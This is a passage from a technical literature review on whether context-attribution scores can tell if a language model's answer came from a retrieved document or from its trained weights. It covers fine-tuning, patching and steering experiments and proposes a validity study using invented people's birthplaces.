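*SCORE* (Shomee, Chaturvedi and colleagues, 2026) rejects measures of context use based on overlap between answer and document, because a model can produce overlapping claims from memory. It instead removes one claim at a time from the context and averages the resulting drops in the model's confidence. However, a claim that the model both read and already knew will score close to zero, just like one it ignored. The average also falls when the retrieved documents contain many irrelevant claims, even if the model depended heavily on one relevant claim.

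### Teaching a model what its documents contain

In *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026) tested removal-based scores by changing what the model knew. They fine-tuned three models on cybersecurity texts and kept the original versions for comparison. Fine-tuning raised accuracy on multiple-choice cybersecurity questions, asked without context, from 42.2% to 76.6% for LLaMA3-8B and from 53.8% to 96.8% for Qwen3-8B.

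Trinh and colleagues built a dataset called WMDP-Cyber++, which pairs each of 1,987 questions with a context made from six passages. Three passages came from the fine-tuning texts and three from a collection that the fine-tuned model had never seen. GPT-4o rated the candidate passages for relevance and joined the chosen ones into a single document, with markers showing where each came from.

The comparison covered ContextCite, AttriBoT, TracLLM and TokenShapley. TracLLM repeatedly halves a long context to find the important parts. It combines leave-one-out scores with the effect of adding a passage to an otherwise empty context. TokenShapley compares the hidden states of the answer's tokens with those of the context's tokens.

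Their measures of sufficiency and necessity use the accuracy of the original model. Suppose it answers 40% of questions correctly without context and 60% with all six passages, a gain of 20 points. If the highest-scoring passage alone raises accuracy to 50%, its sufficiency is 10/20, or 0.5. If removing that passage lowers accuracy to 55%, its necessity is 5/20, or 0.25. A third measure, ranking consistency, compares how a method ranks the passages before and after fine-tuning. It runs from 0 to 1 and gives most weight to the top ranks. The table shows the results for the highest-scoring passage.

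| Model and method | Sufficiency | Necessity | Ranking consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3-8B, ContextCite | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.42 |
| LLaMA3-8B, TokenShapley | 0.46 | 0.06 | 0.43 |
| LLaMA3-8B, AttriBoT | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.36 |
| LLaMA3-8B, TracLLM | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.36 |
| Qwen3-8B, ContextCite | 0.53 | 0.21 | 0.39 |
| Qwen3-8B, TokenShapley | 0.49 | 0.19 | 0.42 |
| Qwen3-8B, AttriBoT | 0.51 | 0.33 | 0.34 |
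| Qwen3-8B, TracLLM | 0.86 | 0.44 | 0.34 |
| Qwen3-32B, ContextCite | 0.57 | 0.07 | 0.56 |
| Qwen3-32B, TokenShapley | 0.62 | 0.05 | 0.46 |
| Qwen3-32B, AttriBoT | 0.56 | 0.07 | 0.47 |
| Qwen3-32B, TracLLM | 0.86 | 0.25 | 0.37 |

The results for Qwen3-32B show overdetermination within the prompt. The top passage alone provided 56% to 86% of the full-context benefit, but removing it reduced the full-context benefit by only 5% to 25%, presumably because other passages contained much the same information. Even TracLLM's top three passages, which provided the whole benefit, had a necessity of only 0.44. TracLLM may have done best because it also tests passages on their own, which reveals useful passages that leave-one-out misses when the prompt contains copies of them.

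The figures for LLaMA3-8B are less reliable. For three of the four methods, every sufficiency and necessity value is a multiple of one eighth, allowing for rounding. This suggests that either the context added very few correct answers or the accuracies were coarsely rounded, so small differences between methods may mean little.

Ranking consistency was low, between 0.34 and 0.56. Trinh and colleagues don't report a random baseline, but two random orderings of six passages would score about 0.33 on average. Some methods' rankings after fine-tuning therefore matched those before it barely better than chance.

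One explanation is that the fine-tuned models hardly needed the context. If Qwen3-8B can answer 96.8% of the questions without any passage, all six may score close to zero, and their ranking would mostly reflect noise. Fine-tuning could also disturb the rankings for reasons unrelated to what the model learned. Fine-tuning another copy on unrelated text would show how much of the change comes from new knowledge.

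### Telling seen passages from unseen ones

Trinh and colleagues also tested whether the scores could separate passages seen in fine-tuning from unseen ones. They used questions that the fine-tuned model answered correctly without context and the original model got wrong. For AttriBoT and TokenShapley, they labelled a passage as contributing through the context if it had at least one sixth of the total score, and otherwise as covered by the weights. For ContextCite and TracLLM, they also considered how well the model could answer without context.

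The best result was 52% of passages classified correctly, where guessing gives 50%. AUROCs, which don't depend on a cut-off, were also close to 0.5 for the two 8-billion-parameter models, so the choice of cut-offs doesn't explain the poor results. This is strong evidence that none of these scores can be used to identify which passages came from the training texts.

The comparison of seen and unseen passages is weaker evidence about the source of an answer, because its labels describe passages, not answers. GPT-4o chose both kinds of passage for their relevance to the question, so both may contain the fact needed to answer it. Trinh and colleagues also describe the questions and correct answers as drawn from the training set. If the model learned the answers directly, it may not need any of the six passages, in which case even a perfect measure of dependence would score all six zero.

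Hidden states may contain more information than the text's probability about whether a document is familiar to the model. *The Attribution Blind Spot* measures how hidden states change when a document is added to the prompt. Across nine models, this change distinguished Wikipedia passages in the training data from later ones with an AUROC of 0.71 to 0.95, while scores based on the text's probability reached at most 0.60. The passages came from different periods, so the method may partly detect newer subject matter, although matching passages by topic made little difference. A signal like this could identify documents that a model might already know, which are the cases where a low removal score is hardest to interpret.

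### Should learning a fact change the score?

Trinh and colleagues treat the unstable rankings as a fault. They argue that a passage still contributes to an answer after the model has learned its content, so the passage's score "should not change".

If the score is meant to measure sufficiency, it can reasonably stay the same after the model is fine-tuned on the answer, because the passage still contains the answer. A measure of dependence should change, because the model no longer needs the passage. A measure of transmission should change only if the model stops reading the answer from the passage and starts recalling it.

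By this standard, the scores from the three methods based on the response's probability shifted downwards after fine-tuning, as measures of dependence should. TokenShapley's scores changed only slightly, possibly because it compares hidden states from the answer and the context. An answer resembles a passage with the same words, whichever source the model used, which is also why Sun and colleagues' context score can be misleading.

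Trinh and colleagues also want a method to show whether an influence came from the context or the weights. A single score per passage can't meet both requirements, because a score that stays the same when the model learns the passage can't show whether the model has learned it. They recognise that more than one number is needed, and suggest that future methods measure the contributions of the context and the weights separately.

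Their main example shows why someone might want a stable score. A passage of software documentation correctly states that a command works in one version of a program, and the model already knows this. A system that discards low-scoring passages might remove the evidence a user needs to check the answer. But that system should keep passages that support the answer, and another program could judge support by comparing the passage with the answer, without information about how the model produced it.

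### Evidence lost behind an unchanged answer

In Lei and Liu's example, a program that shortens documents removes the sentence in a US travel guide that says to drive on the right. One model still answers "the right" from its weights, so a check of its answer finds nothing wrong. It then passes the shortened guide to a second model, which answers "the left" because its weights favor that answer.

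To detect such losses, Lei and Liu compare the model's preferences among all the words it could have written. They take the log-probability of every token at the start of the answer, subtract the average, and do this for both the original context (a) and the edited one (b). Their score is

SELD = 1 − (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

For example, a model might give "Paris", "Lyon" and "Nice" probabilities of 0.90, 0.08 and 0.02 with the original context, and 0.90, 0.02 and 0.08 with the edited one. The leave-one-out score is zero because the probability of "Paris" hasn't changed. LUMINA's formula gives 0.0036 if the three embeddings are at right angles. SELD gives 0.26, because "Lyon" and "Nice" have swapped places. (The scales differ, so only the contrast with zero is meaningful.)

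SELD outperformed the adapted version of LUMINA's context score in the sentence-deletion test described earlier. In the same test, the drop in the original answer's log-probability, on which leave-one-out is based, identified the supporting sentence in only 53.9% of pairs with unchanged answers, close to chance. Lei and Liu acknowledge that selecting pairs with unchanged answers puts this measure at a disadvantage. But those are the pairs that matter here, and the result shows that a removal score may register little when the answer stays the same.

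Most of these pairs still differ from the "Paris" case. Lei and Liu checked 751 pairs in which the deletion removed the only mention of the answer or of a name needed to reach it. The model could answer correctly without any context in only 87 of them. Many of the unchanged answers must therefore have come from guesses or from hints elsewhere in the passage.

A test on MuSiQue, a set of questions that require several facts, comes closer. Each question has a second context designed to make it unanswerable, yet models sometimes repeated a correct answer when given that context. This happened in 271 cases, covering 141 questions. For these cases, Lei and Liu compared the unanswerable context with one of equal length that kept the key paragraphs. Averaged over four models, SELD was higher for the unanswerable context in 67.2% of cases, and the Jensen-Shannon divergence was higher in 58.1%. The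 corrected interval for the difference runs from −1.5 to 19.6 points, so SELD's advantage is uncertain when the model is right without the evidence.

If deleting evidence changes SELD more than deleting an equally long control passage does, information from that evidence has probably reached the model's output. This doesn't show that the information produced the answer. For example, the evidence might have made "Lyon" more likely than "Nice" while the answer, "Paris", came from memory. SELD is also hard to use as a measure of how much evidence a model has lost. Among shortened contexts of similar length that left the answer unchanged, its ranking agreed only about half the time with how much supporting text remained, and the other scores did no better.

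### Which kind of use a score could measure

Leave-one-out, ContextCite and LUMINA's context score may all measure dependence, in which case a score near zero for "Paris" would be correct. The only mistake would be to conclude from that score that the model didn't read the entry.

Testing whether the document is sufficient for the answer requires a model that lacks the fact, like the original models in the fine-tuning experiment. TokenShapley and the context score from Sun and colleagues might serve as rough substitutes, since a passage that supports an answer usually resembles it. But a restaurant guide to Paris could resemble the answer even if it contains nothing about the capital.

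Internal-state scores could measure transmission better than removal does. Transmission concerns what happened while the model wrote one answer, whereas removal compares that run with another in which the model may have switched to its memory. Brink and colleagues' source probe might measure transmission, as might the traces of the source that *Context or Knowledge* finds in a model's cached states. To find out, researchers would have to change what the model reads or recalls and see whether these signals change accordingly.

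The company with the subscription plan needs to know whether the answer would change if the document did. Some philosophers analyze preemption in a similar way, by asking whether altering a cause, rather than removing it, would have altered the effect. A model that answers "Paris" without the entry may still answer "Lyon" if the entry is changed to "Lyon". In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, when a single document contradicted what the models had learned, four of the five models followed the document in at least 94% of cases, even for the facts they were most certain of. A removal score near zero therefore doesn't mean that the model would ignore the new terms.

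## Do interventions show that a measured state decides the source?

When a document and a model's memory hold the same answer, removing the document can't show which one the model used. Researchers can also change the model's internal state directly and observe what happens to the answer. Such interventions can support three claims that are easy to confuse:

- A component affects the output.
- A state affects which source supplies the answer.
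- A score tracks that state.

If a model stops answering correctly when part of it is disabled, that part matters for the answer, but it may not decide whether the model uses the context or its memory. If changing an internal state makes the model switch from one to the other, that state controls the source. To find out whether a score for context use measures anything, researchers have to record the score while they change that state.

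Sun and colleagues' noise and amplification tests made truthful answers less likely, so they support only the claim that certain heads and layers affect the output.

### Patching, steering and the cache

Patching copies an activation from one run of the model into another. Suppose a prompt contains "The capital of France is Lyon", and a researcher replaces one attention head's output with that head's output from a run whose prompt named no city. If the model becomes less likely to answer "Lyon", the head probably carried information from the prompt. Pruning sets a component's output to zero. Steering adds a vector to the model's activations, often the average difference between two kinds of run.

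Researchers can also edit the key-value cache, which stores two vectors, a key and a value, for each token at each layer. When a later token attends to an earlier one, the model uses the earlier token's key to set the attention weight and adds its value in proportion to that weight. The model reuses these entries instead of recomputing them, so a researcher can change them after it answers one question and before it reads the next. A token's entries also depend on the text before it, so the same question leaves different entries after different documents.

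### Switching off attention heads

Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict*, changed the source of models' answers by pruning attention heads. They took questions about capital cities that a model could answer correctly and put a false capital before each question. To measure a head's contribution, they ran the model again with a placeholder instead of the false capital, then copied that head's output into the original run while freezing all the other heads. The more this reduced the false capital's lead over the true one, the more the head had contributed to the answer from the prompt.

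Pruning the heads that favoured the context raised the average share of answers from memory from 49.7% to 93.7% across eight models with 1.3 to 13 billion parameters. Pruning the heads that favoured memory raised the share from the context from 50.3% to 88.8%. Heads chosen using questions about capitals also worked for other relations, but sometimes much less well. In GPT-2 XL, for example, the share of memory answers to questions about countries rose only from 37.2% to 50.9%.

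This supports the claim that the heads affect which source supplies the answer. But they may only carry the document's content, without determining whether the model follows it. Pruning them could then work like deleting the false sentence, which would also make the model answer from memory. Jin and colleagues judged the source from the answers alone and didn't measure a context-use score before and after pruning. They also warn that the pruned heads may have other functions.

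In their other experiments, switching off the late feed-forward networks in GPT-2 XL had little or no effect on the answer, even when it came from memory, while late attention was crucial. This casts doubt on using late feed-forward activity to measure recall, at least in that model.

They also gave GPT-2 XL both a true and a false sentence about a country's capital, and it gave the true answer 97.6% of the time. Blocking attention to different parts of the prompt indicated that the model copied the answer from the true sentence, whereas with only the false sentence present it retrieved the answer through the country's name. This is rare evidence about which source the model uses when the document and the weights hold the same answer, although it comes from one old model.

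### Pushing the model along a direction

Zhao, Devoto and colleagues (2024), in *Steering Knowledge Selection Behaviours in LLMs via SAE-Based Representation Engineering*, adjusted hidden states instead of removing components. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a hidden state as a sum of a few features from a very large set. They gave models passages that contradicted the models' memory, grouped the runs by whether the answer came from the passage or from memory, and selected the features that best predicted this choice. Their method, SpARE, subtracts the features associated with the unwanted source and adds those associated with the wanted one.

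On NQSwap, a set of questions with altered passages, SpARE raised the share of answers Llama3-8B gave from memory from 26.6% to 47.5%, and the share it gave from the document from 42.7% to 77.7%. When Zhao and colleagues only subtracted features, the model gave neither answer. The features therefore affect which source the model uses, but the model probably also needs them for other parts of answering.

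Minder, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It*, looked for a single direction that controls the choice. A typical prompt contained the false sentence "Paris is in England", an instruction to follow or ignore the context, and the question "Where is Paris?" They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on this task and then searched for a direction u, a vector of length 1, in the hidden state h after layer 16. They trained u so that copying only the component along it from a run with the opposite instruction would reverse the model's choice. Once they had found it, they could remove the instruction and set the component to a fixed value c:

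h′ = h − (h · u)u + cu

If hidden states had only two numbers and u were (0, 1), setting c to 6 would change a state of (3, −5) to (3, 6). In the real model, setting c to 6 made the model follow the context, and setting it to −6 made it use its memory. Without the instructions, the model gave the right answer at both settings for 83% of questions, compared with 95% when it had them. The same direction reached 73% in the version of the model that had not been fine-tuned for the task, which makes it less likely that fine-tuning created the mechanism.

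A simpler method takes the average hidden state for a question alone and subtracts the average for the same question after a contradictory passage. *Which Knowledge Should LLMs Trust?* (Lou, Hu and colleagues, 2026) used this difference to steer four models and compared it with the three earlier methods on NQSwap. The table shows the percentage of answers that came from the source being steered towards.

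| Method | Llama-3.1-8B, memory | Llama-3.1-8B, context | Gemma-2-9B, memory | Gemma-2-9B, context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 33.7 | 49.4 | 32.8 | 52.6 |
| Pruning, from Jin and colleagues | 48.3 | 52.4 | 61.5 | 54.3 |
| Learned direction, from Minder and colleagues | 53.5 | 52.3 | 58.6 | 60.7 |
| SpARE, from Zhao and colleagues | 58.7 | 52.7 | 77.3 | 68.3 |
| Average difference, from Lou and colleagues | 56.8 | 55.5 | 80.9 | 65.4 |

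All four methods shifted the choice between context and memory in the intended direction, which is good evidence that models contain states that affect this choice. But the effects on context use in Llama were small, far below those Zhao and colleagues reported for their own method on a slightly different Llama model.

### What a model reports about its source

*Context or Knowledge* examines both which source the model uses and which source it later reports using. It began with 155 candidate facts of eight kinds, including capitals, chemical symbols and authors. Each fact had seven one-sentence documents: one true, two false, two about a different subject, and two neutral, such as "Snow melted slowly on the hills." All seven had the same number of tokens, so later words had the same positions in every run and the researchers could copy cache entries between runs.

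The researchers tested two OLMo and two Qwen3 models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. Each model read a document, answered a question, and then reported whether the answer came from the context or its own knowledge. The researchers instructed the model to follow a relevant document even if it disagreed with the document. They kept only runs with the expected answer and report, usually at least 92% of runs (81% to 82% for OLMo-3-7B with irrelevant facts).

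To test whether the model reports its answer's source by rereading the document, the researchers let it answer "Tokyo" from a false document about France, then deleted the document's cache entries or replaced them with those of an irrelevant fact. The report stayed "context" in every case for all four models, although the models could quote the replacement. Inserting a true document after the model had answered from memory never changed the report either.

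They then took pairs of runs with identical questions and answers but different documents. For example, the model might attribute "Paris" to the context in one run and to its own knowledge in the other. When they copied the cache entries for the question and answer from one run to the other, the model's report always matched the run the entries came from. Copying entries from a run with the same kind of document never changed the report. On longer Wikipedia paragraphs, 97.2% to 100% of reports matched the run the entries came from, and editing the document still had almost no effect.

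For the two smaller models, the researchers looked for the part of the cache responsible. For each layer, they averaged the stored values over the question after true documents and subtracted the corresponding average after irrelevant ones, then did the same for the answer. Adding or subtracting three times these differences reversed 98.9% to 100% of reports, while random directions of the same size reversed at most 1.1%. Adding or subtracting the differences at their original size reversed 0% to 43%, depending on the model and document.

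The researchers also ran a test that did not need this amplification. They copied the whole question-and-answer cache from a donor run, but restored the components along the fitted directions to their original values. For example, if the original vector is (1, 3), the donor's is (5, 2), and the fitted direction is the first number, the result is (1, 2). When they did this to both keys and values, using a rotation that preserved the keys' length, the share of reports that changed fell from 100% to 1.1% in OLMo and 0% in Qwen. Copying only the fitted components changed 97.9% of reports in OLMo and 100% in Qwen. Restoring other components that accounted for a similar amount of the difference between runs still left 100% of reports changed in OLMo and 94.7% in Qwen, so the result doesn't simply reflect how much of the cache the researchers altered.

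They also applied the value directions while the model read the question and answered, with an instruction that favoured the opposite source. The table shows how often the answer switched.

| Steered towards | Model | Fitted directions | Random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | OLMo-3-7B | 71% | 1.6% |
| Memory | Qwen3-8B | 51% | 4.1% |
| Document | OLMo-3-7B | 85% | 24% |
| Document | Qwen3-8B | 73% | 3.2% |

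This supports the claim that the state affects which source supplies the answer. The evidence is especially useful because the directions came from runs in which the model gave the same correct answer with true documents as with irrelevant ones, so they can't simply represent a preference for "Paris" over "Tokyo". The 24% for OLMo shows that almost any push of that size can sometimes move the model towards the document, but the fitted directions did so 3.6 times as often.

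### Was the document available, or did the model use it?

The runs used to find these directions included either a true document, which contained the answer, or an irrelevant one, which did not. The runs therefore differed in whether the answer was available in the prompt, and probably also in whether the model took its answer from there. *Context or Knowledge* acknowledges that the directions could represent availability, use or both.

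Even if editing a state changes whether the model answers from the document or from memory, that state may not decide the source. It could represent only whether the answer is available in the document. If an edit makes the model process the question as though the document lacked the answer, the model will probably answer from memory.

The separate transplants are compatible with this possibility. In three of the four models, copying only the question's entries transferred 75% to 100% of reports, while copying only the answer's entries transferred at most 3%. The model computes the question's entries before it writes any of the answer, so they can record that a relevant document is present, but not that the model went on to copy from it. They could still record a decision to copy, because they include the last position before the answer.

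In a follow-up, the researchers kept a false document in the prompt and changed only the instruction, so that the model answered "Tokyo" in one run and "Paris" in the other. They subtracted the effect of the same instructions with an irrelevant document and used the remaining difference as a direction. Availability was the same in both runs, so this comes closer to isolating use. Steering the answer's values along this direction changed 100% of Qwen3-8B's and 72% of OLMo-3-7B's "context" reports after false documents to "knowledge", but almost never changed Qwen's "knowledge" reports to "context". The direction may also contain information about the answers themselves, because they differed between the instructions.

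Some methods may detect only that the prompt contains a passage, which is an even simpler property than availability. Lou and colleagues computed two further directions by comparing a question alone with the same question after a passage that agreed with the model or was irrelevant. On one dataset, steering away from the contradictory passages raised memory answers from 15.9% to 86.5%. Steering away from the irrelevant passages raised them to 74.0%, although those passages offer no answer to use, so most of the effect didn't require a signal specific to conflict. Steering towards the context was more specific on that dataset. The direction from contradictory passages raised context answers from 81.7% to 96.5%, while the direction from irrelevant passages raised them only to 83.2%.

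A model may represent the presence of a passage separately from whether to follow it. *Context-Grounding Gains Are Mediated by Pre-existing Machinery* (2026) reports two directions for these properties that share only about 2% of their variance. Steering along one while removing the other still had a significant effect in three of four tests. By contrast, Lou and colleagues' directions for contradictory passages and for other passages were very similar, with cosines of 0.875 to 0.899. They compared every kind of passage with no passage, so all of their directions would include the effect of having a passage.

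### Reading a score while the source changes

Zhao and colleagues came closest to testing whether a score tracks the state that determines the source. They edited Llama3-8B at layer 15 to steer it towards either the passage or memory, and took two measurements with and without the edit. One was the performance of a conflict probe like the one described earlier, which rose when they steered towards the passage and fell when they steered towards memory.

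The other measure was how strongly the hidden state's magnitude was concentrated in a few numbers, which is higher when the model normally answers from the passage. Steering towards the passage raised this concentration from layer 19 onwards, and steering towards memory lowered it. The change began four layers after the vector was added, which suggests that the vector didn't produce it merely by being large in a few places. But steering also changed many of the answers, so concentration may reflect the word the model was about to write, or its confidence, instead of the source.

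Minder and colleagues measured the component of the model's internal state along their direction when the prompt told the model to follow or ignore the context. The difference in this component between the two instructions correlated with task performance across versions of Llama, at 0.908. This shows that the component tracks the instruction in capable models, but not that it identifies the source of a single answer when the prompt contains no such instruction.

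In *Context or Knowledge*, the closest thing to a score is the model's own report, which tracks the fitted components almost perfectly. On Borsboom and colleagues' account, this is part of the case for the report's validity, because changing the state changes the report. But after a model had taken "Tokyo" from the document, steering made it report "knowledge". Steering changed the state but not where the answer had come from, so the report's accuracy in ordinary use depends on how well the state matches the answer's actual source.

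None of these experiments included the scores from Sun and colleagues or Yeh and colleagues. Adding Sun and colleagues' context score to a conflict experiment would not be enough to show that it measures use of context, because a score that measured only resemblance to the document would also fall when the answer switched from "Tokyo" to "Paris".

### Plausible numbers from faulty instruments

Interventions can also give misleading results without any obvious sign of failure. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts*, describes six such failures from research on how models judge and refuse harmful requests. Each came from only one or two models:

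- In OLMo-3-7B, the overlap between a set of known moral directions was lower than the overlap expected by chance at the token where the model decided whether to refuse. A low overlap at that token couldn't show that a direction was missing.
- One number held 32% of the variance in Llama-3.1's hidden states, which seemed to threaten every measurement. It caused trouble at the tokens of the request, but not at the decision token.
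- One number held 59% of the variance in Qwen2.5-7B. Random directions with matching variance then had cosines as high as 0.995, so no real direction could stand out.
- Adding up the contributions of individual components in OLMo-3 gave about three times the true total, because this model rescales each block's output before adding it to the residual stream.
- GPT-OSS-20B seemed unable to reverse a refusal, with none of seven changing. Those requests were already at the ceiling for refusal, and a graded series of stronger edits reversed six of ten.
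- Llama and OLMo seemed to respond very differently to an edit at layer 16. Llama had already decided by then, and at layer 12 most of the difference disappeared.

The ceiling problem applies to the reports in *Context or Knowledge*. The model had to choose between two labels, and a change counted only if its preferred label switched. Editing the document might have lowered the probability of "context" from 0.99 to 0.7 without affecting the count. The transplants show that the report can change, but the 0% for document edits doesn't show that the edits had no effect.

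The researchers edited the document after the model had processed it and answered, so the unchanged reports don't show whether the document contributed to the answer. Minder and colleagues' experiment avoids this problem because they edited layer 16, and the answers seemed to enter the final token's state later, mainly around layer 24.

Large individual numbers in hidden states could distort scores that use cosines, including Sun and colleagues' context score. If one number dominates both hidden states, their cosine can be close to 1 even if the rest of their values are unrelated. Reblitz-Richardson didn't test that score or its layer, but did test Llama and Qwen, which are common in this research. The concentration measure that Zhao and colleagues tracked could be even more sensitive to a few large numbers. Dassen and colleagues' parametric force measures the size of what a feed-forward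 layer adds, so on OLMo, researchers would have to measure it after the rescaling. *Context or Knowledge* also used OLMo models, but it copied real cache entries, which doesn't require adding up contributions.

Reblitz-Richardson also reports a failed control, in which steering Llama-3.1-8B along a direction for harmfulness reversed none of its replies, while the most disruptive random directions of the same size reversed 61% to 83%. A reversal therefore may not depend on the particular direction. *Context or Knowledge* included random directions of equal size as a control. Lou and colleagues instead used directions from random splits of the data with the same multiplier, and these had almost no effect. But the average difference between two random groups is normally small, so unless they rescaled it, this control steered the model much less strongly than the direction they were testing.

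A successful intervention can work through a pathway that the model doesn't normally use. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, planted hidden pathways in four language models with up to 7 billion parameters. The pathways stayed inactive on every test prompt, but an intervention could activate them. They then trained directions to make the models switch between "he" and "she". When the planted pathway's activity was visible in individual neurons, 81% to 100% of the successes relied mainly on that pathway, depending on the model and type of pathway.

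This concern applies to Minder and colleagues' direction because they also found it by training for the desired answer. Liu and Chen's check limits later neurons to the range they show in normal runs and measures how much of the decision disappears. In unmodified models, it found unusual activity behind at most 0.8% of successes with standard interventions. When activity was planted, the check detected 80% to 94% of the successes that used a wrong route if the activity was visible in single neurons, but at most 2.6% if each neuron stayed within its normal range. Their experiments also tested grammar and pronouns, not the choice between a document and memory.

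Minder and colleagues found that the component along their direction also changes when a normal instruction does, which makes it less likely that their intervention works through a route the model doesn't normally use. But even if a direction carries information in ordinary runs, setting the component along it to a fixed value can still affect the output through another route. A valid context-use score might then not change with the intervention, because the state it measures in ordinary runs wouldn't have changed.

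## What a study that could settle validity would look like

A study could use existing methods to record context-use and knowledge-use scores while controlling both what the model knows and what it reads. The design proposed below takes its parts from published experiments, but their combination, the predictions and the example numbers are illustrative.

### Choosing a meaning of "use"

The researchers would first have to define "use", because dependence, transmission and sufficiency lead to different predictions when the document and the weights agree. The most practical choice is to define it as how much the answer would change if a source held a different fact, which is the form of dependence that matters to the company with the subscription plan.

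Suppose the researchers invent a man called Tavin Orrell and ask, "Was Tavin Orrell born in Lisbon or Oslo?" They fine-tune three copies of a model. One learns that he was born in Lisbon, another learns Oslo, and the third never learns his birthplace. The document in the prompt can also say Lisbon, say Oslo or leave the birthplace out. Two numbers then measure how much an answer depends on each source:

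C = ln p(answer | document states it) − ln p(answer | document states the other city)

K = ln p(answer | weights hold it) − ln p(answer | weights hold the other city)

For example, the copy that learned Lisbon gives "Lisbon" a probability of 0.95 when the document contains Lisbon. Replacing Lisbon with Oslo in the document lowers that probability to 0.10, so C is ln(0.95/0.10), or 2.25. The copy that learned Oslo still gives "Lisbon" a probability of 0.85 when the document contains Lisbon, so K is ln(0.95/0.85), or 0.11. The document and the model's memory agreed in the original run, but the answer depended far more on the document.

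This shows which source the model would follow if the two differed, but it doesn't establish which one the model used when they agreed. A model might also handle conflicting sources differently from matching ones. A developer who claims that a score measures transmission would therefore need the steering test described later as well as C and K.

Offering two cities puts both names in every prompt, so a score can't do well just by detecting that the answer's word is there. But limiting the answers may also make a score track context use less well. In *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models*, Du, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues (2024) ran an early validity test of a context-dependence score, which measures how far a context shifts the model's distribution over answers. Contexts that changed the model's answer to the one they gave had significantly higher scores for 59% of topics with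 open questions, but for only 34% with yes-or-no questions. The study should therefore repeat its main comparisons with open questions.

### Teaching the facts

Part 3.1 of *Physics of Language Models* (2023) gives a method for inventing people. It drew the birth dates, birth cities and other details of 100,000 people independently at random, so a model can't work out a birthplace from the rest of a biography. In Part 3.2 of *Physics of Language Models* (2023), models recalled over 96.6% of facts after training on five differently worded biographies per person with the sentences shuffled, but only 9.7% after training on one biography per person. Those models learned the biographies in pretraining, so a pilot would have to find how many biographies per person an existing model needs.

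The researchers could divide 3,000 people into three equal groups and rotate the groups across three copies of the model, so that each person's birthplace is Lisbon in one copy's training data, Oslo in another's and missing from the third's (with other pairs of cities for other people). Each copy is trained on the same number of biographies of each person, with another detail of similar length replacing any missing birthplace. The names are then equally familiar to all three copies, and the researchers can run the same prompt and answer through each. Trinh and colleagues' comparison of a fine-tuned model with its original lacked this control, since only the fine-tuned model had received the extra training.

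The order of training also matters. In *Fresh in memory*, Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025) taught Llama-3.2-1B about 16,000 people in six successive stages. Linear probes could tell people from the first stage from those in the last with over 90% accuracy, though the signal also reflected how much training each group had received. Accuracy was still about 63% after 30 further passes through the mixed data, compared with 50%, or chance, when they mixed all the data from the start. If a validity study taught some facts later than others, a score meant to measure knowledge use might instead detect how recently the model learned them, so each copy should learn everything in one shuffled run.

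A model may not recall a fact it was exposed to, so *LUMOS* (2026) classifies a model's knowledge by both exposure and accuracy. With two options, one correct answer proves little because it could be a guess. A birthplace should count as learned only if the copy taught Lisbon answers "Lisbon" and the copy taught Oslo answers "Oslo", over several phrasings and with an irrelevant document. *Memory vs. Context?* (Fouilhé, Asher and Muller, 2026) shows why this check is necessary. The smaller Pythia models and GPT-2 almost never gave the correct author of a book when the prompt named another, but they couldn't name the author without the false statement either, so they had no memory for the prompt to override.

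The researchers would also need to control the length and phrasing of the prompts. When Fouilhé and colleagues inserted 128 tokens of unrelated prose about plant cells between a false statement and the question, the share of answers that Pythia-2.8B took from the prompt rose from 29% to 93%. In some Qwen3 and Ministral models, similar filler lowered that share by 28 to 39 percentage points. Every condition should therefore have a document of the same length. Each fact also needs several phrasings, because rephrasing the question alone changed Qwen3-14B's reliance on memory by up to 95 points.

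### What each score should do

The table gives the predictions for a valid context-use score, a valid knowledge-use score, a score that measures only uncertainty, and a score that measures only how closely the answer resembles the document. The predictions that best distinguish the four scores are in bold.

| Fact in weights | Fact in document | Model's answer | Context use | Knowledge use | Uncertainty | Text similarity |
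|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | A guess | Low | **Low** | **High** | Low |
| Yes | No | Learned city | **Low** | **High** | **Low** | Low |
| No | Yes | Document's city | **High** | **Low** | **Low** | High |
| Yes | Yes, and they agree | Shared city | Follows C | Follows K | Low | High |
| Yes | Yes, but they conflict | Document's city | High | Low | Raised | High |
| Yes | Yes, but they conflict | Learned city | Low | High | Raised | Low |
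| Yes | No, but it mentions the learned city | Learned city | **Low** | High | Low | **High** |
| No | Only by ruling out the other city | Remaining city | **High** | Low | Low | **Low** |

The first three rows separate knowledge use from uncertainty. A model that has never learned the birthplace is uncertain but has no fact to recall, so a knowledge-use score that is highest in that case is probably measuring uncertainty. Guesses also come from the weights in a broad sense, so the developer of a score should say beforehand whether it covers guesses or only the recall of facts. To compare recall with reading, the researchers should choose answers that the model gives with equal probability in both cases, so that confidence can't explain a difference in scores.

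The last two rows separate context use from resemblance. In one, the document might say, "Tavin Orrell often visits Lisbon." If the copy that learned Lisbon then answers "Lisbon" from memory, the answer resembles the document without depending on it. In the other, the document says, "Tavin Orrell was not born in Oslo", and the copy without the fact has to infer Lisbon by elimination. That copy uses the context even though it can't copy the answer from a document that never mentions Lisbon. The researchers can check both cases with C by swapping the cities in the document. *From Copying to Composition* (2026) points out that a correct answer can show that the context was useful without showing how the model used it.

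*What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) proposes a related standard, under which a representation counts as learned only if no comparably simple function of the input already produces it. Comparing the three copies applies a strict version of this standard to the knowledge-use score. The copies process identical text, so a function of the text alone gives the same value for all of them. If the score rises in the copies that learned the fact, it must reflect something about the model.

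Another comparison would change the model's uncertainty without changing the source of its answer. One instruction would let the model begin its answer with either the city or the word "In", and another of equal length would tell it to begin with the city. Under the first instruction, the model would be less certain about its next token but no less certain about the birthplace. When it writes "Lisbon" first, the two use scores should not differ between the instructions.

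### Changing the amount of evidence

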